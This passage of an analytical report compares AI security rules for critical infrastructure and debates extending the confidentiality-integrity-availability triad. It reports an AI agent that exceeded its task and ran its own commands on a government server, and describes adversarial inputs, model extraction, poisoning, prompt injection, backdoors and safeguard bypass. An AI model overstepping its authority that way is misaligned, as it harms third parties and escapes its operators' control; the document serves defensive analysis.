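Annex III also covers AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour, but a ballot scanner probably falls outside this clause. Under the Act, a system's classification depends on the use its provider intends, and manufacturers intend scanners to record votes, even though a scanner that misreads thousands of bubbles does influence the outcome. The clause also excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software for organising a campaign, so lawmakers seem to have had tools for persuading voters in mind.

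A court could read the provision more broadly, because the preamble gives protecting the right to vote as one reason for it. Even then, the manufacturer of a ballot scanner that uses machine learning might claim the Act's exemption for systems that perform a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk. The manufacturer could therefore sell the scanner in Europe without having to meet Article 15. American scanners are subject to state law and the voluntary federal voting-system guidelines.

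### The postponement to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for the uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* places critical infrastructure in the December 2027 group.

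Lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties applied, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Harmonised standards turn general legal requirements into specific procedures, and a provider that follows them can presume that its system complies.

The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Power and water equipment can stay in service for decades, so a utility that buys a fault detector in 2027 might still be using it in 2045 without Article 15 ever having applied to it.

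### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most specific official advice for plant and grid operators. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber centre and seven other agencies. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the equipment needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes.

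The agencies give their firmest warning about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible falsehoods. The agencies expect operators to use simpler predictive models close to the machinery and language models mainly on business networks, with data exported from the plant. They recommend sending this data out without giving the AI a permanent connection back in, an arrangement that a data diode enforces. They also advise limiting an AI system's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

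Several recommendations apply directly to a model that misreads an input. Operators should include adversarial inputs and poisoning in threat assessments, and regularly try to attack their own systems. They should test the AI away from live equipment first, train staff to check its output against other sensors, and set thresholds for returning to conventional control.

The agencies also want operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a pump has one real fault every 100 days, and a model checks it 1,000 times a day and raises a false alarm in only 1 per cent of the checks. Staff would receive 10 false alarms a day, or about 1,000 for every real fault.

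Some equipment now arrives with AI already built in, so the guidance includes demands for operators to make of their vendors. A vendor should:

- describe the AI features in the contract and supply a list of software components, including where the models run
- tell the operator if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- accept limits on how it uses the operator's data, including for training
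- explain whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection
- let the operator switch AI features off under agreed conditions

The clause requiring vendors to notify customers of improper advice goes further than ordinary vulnerability disclosure. A vendor could decide that a misread input is not a software bug and never issue a security notice, but the clause would still oblige it to tell its customers. However, nothing in the guidance is mandatory, and a small water utility may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause.

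### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST is developing two sets of voluntary guidelines. The first adapts its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. For each of the framework's goals, the preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds considerations for AI and proposes a priority from 1 to 3. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Its examples of AI uses that need securing include balancing the load on a power grid.

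The draft treats adversarial input as a new class of vulnerability that organisations should identify, track and record, with the highest priority. Megas and colleagues also explain why recovery can be harder than with ordinary software. A company can often undo a faulty software update by restoring the previous version, but earlier versions of a model may have the same weakness, so the company may have to train a new one.

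Comments on the draft closed in January 2026, and NIST held working sessions in April and May. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency is still reviewing the comments. The name change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The second set, called control overlays, is more practical. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls, such as access limits and event logging. An overlay selects the controls relevant to a particular kind of system and explains how to apply them. In January 2026 NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. One of the outline's two examples is equipment maintenance. Its controls include giving each person and program only the permissions it needs, preventing the extraction of information about the model, and automatically monitoring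 for poisoning and for inputs designed to mislead. Under the outline, organisations should also not deploy a model until it meets quality measures, but each organisation defines these measures itself.

The outline is written for systems of "moderate" impact, NIST's middle category. Many control systems whose failure could black out a region would fall in the high category, so their operators would need to add controls. NIST planned to publish a first full draft by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In October its project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the outline and an earlier concept paper.

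NIST is also planning guidance on trustworthiness, which is broader than security. The concept note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) sets out the idea. One of its examples, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop of Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors.

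### North American grid reliability standards

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. The standards classify computer systems as high, medium or low impact, according to how much a compromise would harm the grid. FERC describes the standards as results-based, meaning they do not specify a technology and each company decides how to comply.

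A learned model inside a covered control system therefore comes under the same rules as the software around it. The company has to control who can reach the system, install security patches, and record and test changes. None of these duties requires the company to find out how the model responds to slightly altered readings.

The CIP standards also leave out some models, because they apply only to equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A state estimator is usually covered, but a model that forecasts the next day's demand may not be.

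NERC's roadmap for the standards set out to compare them with emerging risks, including AI (Buchanan, July 2026, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*). The roadmap found that most of the operational technology running the grid is now outside the high and medium categories, where the strictest rules apply (NERC, 2026). According to the American Public Power Association, it proposed wider use of multi-factor authentication and better protection for data that crosses public networks. Both measures would make it harder to falsify readings, but neither involves testing AI models.

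Other recent changes concern computing in general. In March 2026 FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards, mainly to accommodate virtual machines. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a parallel set of "100-series" standards that NERC is exploring for cloud services and other outside providers. These standards could affect utilities that rent an AI model, because the model usually runs on the vendor's servers.

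### State laws on model weights

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a safety framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply even if its framework requires little.

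Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and kept it secret, the developer would not have to report the theft under that clause, although RAND considered this kind of theft the hardest to stop.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

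The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and the equipment it runs on. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

### One failure under each set of rules

Suppose an attacker gets into a substation's network and changes the voltage readings by a few per cent. The software and weights of the voltage classifier described earlier are intact, but it wrongly predicts that the voltage will recover. The operator gets no warning, and a region loses power for four hours.

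| Rules | Prevention | Testing of the model | Reporting | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required, to an "appropriate" level | Required, against measures the provider chooses | Depends on the harm | From December 2027 |
| December 2025 guidance | Advised | Advised, including simulated attacks | Voluntary | None |
| NIST profile and overlays | Advised | Advised, against measures the organisation chooses | Advised | None, and unfinished |
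| CIP standards | Required for networks and devices, not for the model | Not required | Required if the attacker compromised or disrupted a covered system | Now |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Now in California, January 2027 in New York |

The state laws don't cover a voltage classifier because it is far too small. The CIP standards could have prevented the attack by keeping the intruder out of the substation, which may be more effective than making the classifier robust. They also have the shortest reporting deadline, one hour after the company decides an incident is reportable. The reports go to an industry information-sharing centre and to CISA, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Technical Talk with RF* (2026).

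RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026) notes that NERC received only one such report in 2025. Successful attacks may be rare, or companies may fail to recognise them. An engineer investigating the blackout would find that the classifier had the correct software but gave a wrong answer, and might record an equipment fault.

Under the AI Act, the provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A four-hour power cut is serious but reversible, so the provider might not have to report it unless someone was badly hurt or the cut seriously damaged property or the environment.

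The answers change if the attacker alters an outside weather service instead. The attacker never breaks into the utility's network, but the utility's demand forecast is wrong and some customers lose power the next day. The forecasting system is probably not a safety component under the AI Act and may not be a covered system under the CIP standards. Mandatory rules might then require neither prevention nor testing, and only the voluntary guidance would have recommended that the utility consider the risk.

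### Cost and overlapping duties

Before the EU postponed its deadline, companies worried that they would have to comply without enough standards or technical guidelines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendment as an attempt to simplify the Act and reduce the burden on companies. The delay helps companies that would have had to guess what a regulator would accept, but it also leaves infrastructure without the Act's protection for another 16 months.

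Bauer Group's *Accuracy, Robustness, Cybersecurity* points out that Article 15 has much in common with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products containing software. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if its documents show the necessary level of protection. Reporting duties are harder to combine. After one attack on a European grid, the utility might have to give an early warning within 24 hours under the EU's network security directive, while the manufacturer might have to report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours and a serious AI incident within 2 to 15 days.

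In the United States, voluntary advice may become compulsory in practice. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) suggests that regulators could use NIST's profile to judge whether a company has been careful enough. A utility that followed all the official advice would need separate test equipment, records of every AI input and output, regular simulated attacks, and staff who understand both the model and the machinery. Small utilities may not be able to afford this. For them, the most useful advice from CISA and its partners may be to check first whether an established technology would do the job without AI.

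### Robustness without an agreed measure

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but gives no number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 analysis of the provision, identifies problems with measuring either property and with the vague requirement that systems perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle". It also distinguishes accidental changes to a model's inputs, which the Act covers under robustness, from deliberate ones, which it covers under cybersecurity. If a voltage reading is 3 per cent too high, a classifier receives the same input whether a worn sensor or an attacker caused the error, so a provider may need to test for both at once.

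A robustness result can depend heavily on the test. In the ballot-scanner experiments, one network seemed fairly robust under a standard attack, failed completely under a corrected one, and did well again on printed ballots, so a manufacturer could truthfully report any of the three results.

*Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a question on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer yes after running only the faulty attack. NIST's outline has a similar weakness, because an organisation can choose a quality measure that its model already meets.

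A more informative rule would specify the test conditions, including how much the attacker knows, how large a change they can make, and whether they can adapt the attack to the defence. It would also require tests with any real sensors, printers or other equipment that inputs pass through. The argument against writing one fixed score into law is that attacks improve, and a ballot scanner and a pump monitor can tolerate different numbers of mistakes. Standards bodies can revise such details more easily than lawmakers. But CISA and its partners found that current international AI standards mostly suit office technology, so operators of physical equipment still have to decide for themselves how much robustness is enough.

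## What failed in each case, and the properties proposed in addition to the triad

The rules on AI in infrastructure mostly leave organisations to decide which model failures to test for, and that decision depends partly on which properties they set out to protect. Some researchers argue that confidentiality, integrity and availability don't cover important failures of AI systems, and they propose additional properties. Others think the three are enough if interpreted more broadly.

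### The three questions applied to the cases

The table lists, for each case, what someone did without permission, which control held and what failed. Incidents come first, followed by experiments on commercial services, laboratory work, simulations and a constructed example.

| Case | Evidence | Done without permission | Control that held | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kudankulam, 2019 | Incident | Malware collected information from the office network | Separation from the control system | Secrecy of office data |
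| Leak of Meta's model, 2023 | Incident | Someone passed on the weights | None that prevented copying | Secrecy of the weights and control over their use |
| Distillation of Claude, 2026 | Incident, as Anthropic describes it | Copiers opened fraudulent accounts and broke the terms of use | Access controls on the weights file | The owner's exclusive use of the model's abilities |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Incident | An agent ran its own instructions on the server | None that stopped it | Limits on the agent's actions |
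| Translation service | Experiment on a live service | Nothing clear | Account checks and length limits | Timely response |
| Last layer of OpenAI's models | Experiment on a live service | Nothing clear | Access controls on the weights file | Secrecy of one layer |
| Ballot scanner | Laboratory | A printer added noise to ballots | Software hash and seals | Correct reading of a bubble |
| Power use and emissions | Laboratory | Possibly nothing, if the attacker owns the device | Access controls on the weights file | Secrecy of some weights |
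| Grid meters | Simulation | An intruder changed readings | The check for faulty meters, which worked as designed | Correct estimate of the grid's condition |
| Weather data | Simulation | An intruder changed an outside service's data | The utility's own network controls | Correct demand forecast |
| Heat-exchanger model | Simulation | An intruder changed sensor readings | Limits on the normal range | Correct prediction |
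| Grid assistant | Constructed example | An outsider corrupted a document | Accurate meters | Safe switching |

Nine of the twelve rows include an unauthorised act, so even the narrowest reading of the triad covers part of most cases. But the breach may be at another organisation. The ballot noise, the false weather data and the corrupted document all came from a supplier, so the election office or utility could have kept its own files intact. In the other three rows, the attacker may have done nothing forbidden. A customer sent a short text to a translator, researchers sent queries that OpenAI's interface accepted, and a device's owner measured its emissions.

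The evidence is stronger for some failures than for others. Models have been copied using their answers, and agents have exceeded their tasks, outside the laboratory. None of the four incidents involved a model misreading a slightly altered input. Evidence for that failure comes from experiments and simulations, although Vassilev and colleagues also cite cases in which altered images made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes and made models mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

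### The argument for new properties

The case for extending the triad has five steps:

1. Confidentiality, integrity and availability concern permission. They fail when someone reads, changes or blocks information without it.
2. A model can give a wrong answer, reveal its parameters or recommend a harmful action in response to permitted inputs.
3. Such a failure may therefore breach none of the three.
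4. Organisations choose their controls, tests and incident reports by asking which of the three is at risk.
5. They will therefore overlook these failures unless the list names them.

The experiments support the claim about permitted inputs well, but the claim that the triad concerns only permission is weaker. US law defines availability as "timely and reliable access", so a six-second wait for a translation arguably fails the definition even though nobody blocked access. The law also forbids "improper" modification, which is broader than "unauthorised" modification.

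The evidence is mixed on whether organisations overlook what the triad doesn't name. Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, argues that organisations set up their incident response for crashes and data breaches, so a gradual decline in decision quality doesn't trigger it. The grid standards are consistent with this, since they require controls on networks and devices but no test of how a model responds to altered readings. However, NIST included protection against misleading inputs in its draft control overlay without adding a fourth property.

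Naming a property also doesn't guarantee that anyone works on it. Banerjee and Aarne treat backdoors and secret loyalties as failures of integrity, which has been part of the triad since the 1970s. They say government and industry neglect the integrity of AI systems and give more attention to confidentiality.

### The reply that the triad is enough

Defenders of the triad accept that these failures happen but classify them by their effects. A misread ballot is an integrity failure if integrity includes correct output, and copying a model's parameters is a confidentiality failure if confidentiality includes what someone can infer from the model's answers.

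In *Securing AI Systems*, written for Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) sorted attacks into eleven types by technique and listed eleven kinds of impact. They placed the impacts under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and all eleven attack types fit. Model extraction harms confidentiality by leaking the model. Altered inputs and poisoned training data harm integrity by making the model malfunction. Inputs that take too long to process harm availability by wasting computation.

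The mapping also shows the limits of such labels. Prompt injection alone can lead to six of the eleven impacts, and those six involve all three properties. Someone who knows only that integrity failed can't tell whether to look for a poisoned document, a corrupted training set or an altered image. Kiribuchi and colleagues keep techniques and impacts apart for this reason. They also assume ordinary security is already in place, so they leave out plain theft of a model file, the case the triad covers best.

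*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) proposes a formal security game in which an attacker with stated abilities tries to make a model violate a stated condition. It calls the triad "still the most meaningful notion" for both safety and security. Its definition of integrity covers the input data, the model and the output, and includes protection against incorrect or unreliable answers as well as tampered ones.

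If any incorrect answer violates integrity, as this wording implies, no model has full integrity, because every model makes some mistakes even without an attacker. Integrity in this sense is a matter of degree, unlike a hash check, which either passes or fails. NIST avoids this problem by counting only deliberate interference, but an investigator would then have to know whether an attacker or a worn sensor caused a wrong reading before deciding whether integrity had failed.

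In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security noticed early that "availability" and "integrity" don't quite have their usual meanings when applied to AI. "Connectionist" is their term for neural networks and similar trained models. Their example of an attack on availability makes a spam filter block legitimate messages, so the filter still runs normally but gives wrong answers. They explain in a footnote that the meanings differ because most so-called availability attacks on AI are really large-scale violations of the integrity of its output. They kept the terms because other researchers already used them this way.

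The meaning of confidentiality has changed in a similar way. Vassilev and colleagues point out that even if a developer uses cryptography to keep data secret throughout training, the finished model may still reveal some of it to anyone who asks the right questions. The developer would then have achieved confidentiality only in the older sense.

A broad reading of the triad also has to be subdivided before anyone can apply it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things that confidentiality protects, including the developer's hidden instructions to a model, and splits integrity into four kinds, but it still adds three more properties. *AI Security Map* (2025) lists 13 harms that follow from a breach of the triad and puts other elements in a separate table, but it finds that integrity affects many of those elements. Once integrity has four kinds, each with its own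 controls, the two sides disagree mainly about labels, because a checklist with four kinds of integrity can require the same work as one with four properties.

### The additions compared

The table compares nine proposed properties. The first three come from the security researcher Donn Parker, who in 1998 expanded the triad to six properties, now known as the Parkerian hexad.

| Property | Definition | A case it explains | A case it misses | Can anyone measure it? |
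|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession or control | The owner keeps hold of the information, whether or not a thief can read it | Theft of encrypted weights | Misread ballots | Partly, because an inventory can reveal a missing disk but not a secret copy |
| Authenticity | The information is genuine | False weather data | Copying through queries | Yes for its source, harder for its truth |
| Utility | The information is in a usable form | A poisoned model that answers promptly but uselessly | An occasional misread ballot | Yes, by performance on the task |
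| Non-repudiation | Nobody can credibly deny an action they took | The dispute over who ran the distillation accounts | Misread ballots | Yes, with signed records |
| Resistance to misuse | The owner's restrictions on a model hold | Hackers who posed as a security firm to use Claude | False meter readings | Only for the attacks tried |
| Contextual security | An agent follows its user's intent, free from manipulation | Prompt injection | The Medicare breach | With difficulty, because intent is often unstated |
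| Trust | People have good reason to believe what the AI tells them | The corrupted maintenance note | Copying through queries | Partly, by checking its claims |
| Autonomy | People keep their independent judgement | An operator who approves by habit | A system that acts with nobody supervising | Partly, in experiments with people |
| Safety | The system doesn't harm people or its surroundings | An overloaded power line | Copying through queries | Yes, where physical limits exist |

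#### Parker's hexad

Parker's usual example of losing possession is a thief who takes a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN. The thief hasn't opened the envelope, so the PIN is still secret, but the owner has lost control of it. A stolen file of encrypted weights is in the same position until the thief finds the key. Some engineers extend the idea to equipment, where losing control includes being unable to change a machine's settings or see what it is doing. Stuxnet would then count as a loss of control, because its recorded readings hid what the centrifuges were doing.

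Adding utility as a property separates two failures that NIST groups under availability. A service that doesn't respond is unavailable, while a poisoned model that responds with nonsense has lost its utility. The owner can fix the first by restarting a server, but may have to retrain the model to fix the second.

Parker also defined integrity narrowly, as information being whole and unimpaired, even if it is wrong. He put agreement with reality under authenticity. A scanner's record of a vote that nobody cast could therefore have integrity without being authentic. The broad reading instead puts correct output under integrity.

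#### Authenticity and non-repudiation

Help Net Security's *A humble proposal* would add authenticity and non-repudiation to the triad. Its example is an employee who changes a supplier's bank details, so that a payment goes to the wrong account, and then blames the software. The company can't prove otherwise. The example is clear, but the article's evidence about existing standards is weak because it relies on answers from ChatGPT for some of them.

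Its definition of authenticity requires a verified source, which a digital signature can show. Parker's also requires the content to be true, so a signature isn't enough. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, authenticity concerns whether people can tell that a machine produced the output. The definitions of the added properties therefore vary, as do those of the original three.

Laws arrange the list of security properties differently. The current U.S. Code includes authenticity and non-repudiation under integrity. An earlier provision, reproduced in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), did the same but also listed authentication as a fourth item. The EU's network security directive and its rules for the financial sector both list authenticity separately. A bank needs signatures and reliable logs under any of these arrangements, so the detailed rules probably matter more than how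 the list is arranged.

#### Misuse as an attacker's goal

Misuse, which NIST's taxonomy adds for generative models, is an attacker's goal, not a property of the system. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) defines it as deliberately getting around technical restrictions imposed by the system's owner, such as a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Cisco, which employs one of the taxonomy's authors, notes that the previous edition already included misuse.

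Kiribuchi and colleagues instead list a bypassed safeguard as an impact on integrity. NIST's separate category is useful because the victim is different. A customer who tricks a model into helping with a break-in gets the answer they wanted, and the harm falls on a third party. But NIST's definition depends on the owner's restrictions, so if a model is released without safeguards, an attacker has nothing to bypass, no matter how dangerous the model is.

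A tester can count how often attempts to bypass a safeguard succeed, but a low rate is only a lower limit on the risk, because someone with more time may find a better method. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, and training that makes the behaviour rarer doesn't remove that prompt.

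#### Contextual security

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the triad and adds contextual security for agents. The idea comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the social setting. For example, a patient's test results may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. An agent is contextually secure if its actions match what the user wants and are free from an attacker's influence.

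This describes prompt injection well, but it fits the Medicare breach poorly. The agent was trying to find the spending figures the researchers wanted, and no attacker had manipulated it. A user's intent usually includes unwritten limits, such as not breaking into a server, and a tester would have to guess them.

#### Trust and autonomy

Aydin adds trust and autonomy, which concern the people who rely on an AI system. For trust, they must be able to trace a claim to its source, see how uncertain it is and check it independently. For autonomy, they must keep making their own decisions, which the system can support by, for example, making them pause before they approve something.

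Aydin, an independent researcher, tried to measure seven related weaknesses in 12,180 trials on seven kinds of AI system. The effect of a defence is

η = 1 − (attack success with the defence ÷ attack success without it)

so 1 means the defence stopped every attack, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative number means it made matters worse. Prompts that told models to verify information were meant to stop them from accepting planted errors. Their median effect was −0.32, which means that attacks succeeded about a third more often. This is a useful warning against adding a safeguard without testing it on the system in question.

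The overall risk score is less reliable. It multiplies the attack success rate by the impact and by a factor for differences between systems, then rescales the seven results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. Aydin set the impact to 1 for every weakness, so the score does not measure harm. Role confusion, in which a model adopts a persona that overrides its limits, scored 0 even though the attack succeeded about 22 per cent of the time. If the study had included an eighth weakness that never succeeded, role confusion would have scored 2.3.

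The evidence for autonomy comes from an experiment with 151 people, in which a three-minute lesson on checking AI output improved their security-related decisions by about 8 percentage points. This result suggests that training helps, but the experiment didn't measure how much independent judgement a particular control-room system leaves its operators.

### Safety and security

Safety has the longest history of the proposed additions, but researchers distinguish it from security in two ways. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, base the distinction on what needs protection, so safety means preventing a system from harming the world around it and security means protecting the system from malicious people. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, base it on the cause of harm, so safety deals with unintended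 harm and security with deliberate attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The two definitions agree on most cases but not on the Medicare breach. Nobody attacked OpenAI's agent or intended the break-in, so Lin and colleagues would probably call the breach a safety failure at OpenAI. For Services Australia, it was an ordinary security breach, because an outsider ran commands on its server without permission.

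Lin and colleagues show why accidental damage and deliberate attacks require different controls. A sender can add a checksum, a number computed from the message, so that the receiver notices accidental damage. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum, so protecting against attackers requires a code that nobody can compute without a secret key. The grid's check for bad data resembles a checksum, because it catches broken meters but not readings that someone has calculated to agree with one another.

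Attackers also change how risk is estimated. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure with a one-in-a-million chance of happening by accident may happen every time an attacker controls the conditions. A controller that processes 1,000 readings a day would fail this way by accident about once every three years, but an attacker who knows which reading triggers the failure can cause it every day. Security engineers therefore have to consider the worst input, rather than the average failure rates that safety engineers can use for accidents.

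Security failures often cause safety failures, as when a false reading leads to an overload, but they don't always. Critics of jailbreak research say the bomb-making advice models give is too crude to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard has still failed, and that researchers should learn to protect such safeguards before models can give better advice. Nuclear negotiators and regulators have long treated safety and security separately, but the IAEA suggested in 2023 that the two communities should share more knowledge.

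### A test for a new property

Each added property takes time to apply and may duplicate an existing one, so a longer list is not necessarily better. A new property is worth adding if it covers a failure that the others miss, calls for a different control, and can be checked by someone other than the developer. The cases suggest five candidates.

#### Robustness of behaviour

A robust model keeps giving the right answer when someone changes its input slightly. A hash can verify the software's integrity, but robustness requires adversarial training, a simpler model or a second kind of sensor. Robust classification is hard, and so is filtering out adversarial inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting these inputs is equivalent to classifying them robustly.

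Testers can check robustness only for a stated kind and size of change. They can prove it for a simple model, but they usually test a large network by attacking it. A lack of robustness counts as a new kind of failure under the statute's definition of integrity, but not under NIST's.

#### Resistance to inference from permitted use

This property limits what someone can learn about a model or its training data from answers they are entitled to receive. Access controls can't provide it, so the developer has to change the model's answers or how it is trained.

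For training data, there is an exact measure called differential privacy. It compares what a system would produce with and without one person's record:

P(output with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output without the record)

When ε is 0.1, including a person's record makes any output at most about 11 per cent more likely, so an observer learns very little about whether it was included. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows an output to become more than 300 million times as likely. This is the worst case, and the actual leakage may be much smaller, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend also testing systems with real attacks.

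Differential privacy protects the training records but gives no guarantee against copying the model. A practical measure of parameter protection is how many queries it takes to make a copy of a given quality. No provider can eliminate the risk of copying, because an answer that helps a customer can also help someone copy the model. This property is therefore better defined by the effort copying requires than by secrecy.

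#### Bounded authority

Limits on what an agent can do are easier to verify than its intentions. A tester can list the agent's permissions, attempt forbidden actions and see whether anything outside the model blocks them. Security engineers already apply this idea, called least privilege, to people and programs.

It is harder to show that bounded authority names a new failure. An agent that breaks into a server has gained unauthorised access, and one that uses a valid permission to overload a power line has caused a safety failure, so bounded authority is better understood as a control that supports several properties. It still belongs on a checklist, because a company that protects only its own data might not consider what its agent could do to someone else's.

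#### Safe physical operation

A power line can overload even when every file is secret, unaltered and available. Engineers guard against this with a relay, a fixed limit or another control that responds to the equipment's condition. Physical safety is easier to check than most of the other proposed properties because engineers can measure current, temperature and pressure against known limits.

This property belongs to the whole plant, not to the model or its data. An organisation that uses AI to search documents does not need it, but for a power grid or a reactor it is usually the reason for protecting the data.

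#### Recovery without trusting the model

Restoring a backup of a trained model also restores its weaknesses. Recovery therefore needs a source of information and a method that don't depend on the model, such as paper ballots and people to count them.

An organisation can check this with a drill in which it switches the model off, or assumes that its past results are wrong, and measures how long staff take to reach a reliable result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that companies keep the human expertise that an assistant replaced, and a drill would also show whether that expertise had been lost. Of the five candidates, safe physical operation and recovery meet all three conditions most clearly.

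### What elections, grids and nuclear plants already did

Most of these ideas are older than the current models. Election offices that keep paper ballots can recover from a scanner's errors whatever caused them, and the formal version of this requirement is called software independence. The inference problem is also old in elections, because the published total reveals how each person voted if everyone in a small precinct votes for the same candidate.

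Grid operators keep spare capacity and practise restarting after a blackout. Their protective relays help the grid operate safely and limit what any instruction can do.

Nuclear plants have the most extensive protections. A separate safety system limits what the control system can do, and US rules cover both the operation of equipment and recovery from a cyber attack.

However, engineers designed many of these measures for accidents. Spare capacity and the grid's check for bad data, for example, protect much less against an attacker who chooses the errors. The three sectors also had little reason to worry about someone copying a machine by studying its outputs, because a relay or a pump controller contained little that its manufacturer didn't already sell with the device.

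### Where the properties conflict

Transparency helps both auditors and attackers, and Lin and colleagues give it as an example of a conflict between safety and security. Deciding whether to publish a model's weights is easier if officials can recover without the model. A county that checks its election results against paper ballots can publish its scanner's weights at less risk. A bank usually has no comparable second record for its fraud filter, so it has more reason to keep the weights secret.

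Accuracy and robustness also pull against each other. Suppose an election office compares three models:

| Model | Ordinary marks read correctly | Marks read correctly under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.5% | 20% |
| B | 98% | 70% |
| C | 97% | 60% |

The office can reject C because B is better in both columns. Vassilev and colleagues call B a Pareto improvement on C, meaning that it gains on one measure without losing on another. The office can't choose between A and B from the numbers alone. An office with strong audits might prefer A, which reads more voters' marks correctly, and rely on the audits to detect an attack. An office that rarely checks its paper ballots would have more reason to choose B.

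Keeping a service available can also make its answers worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes generative systems that respond to heavy demand by switching to a smaller model or skipping the search for relevant documents. The service stays up, and users may not notice the drop in quality. The paper recommends that contracts specify a minimum model and that the system report a failure instead of giving worse answers without notice. In a control room, an operator can turn to the manual after seeing an error message, but has no reason to do so after getting a fluent answer from a weaker model.
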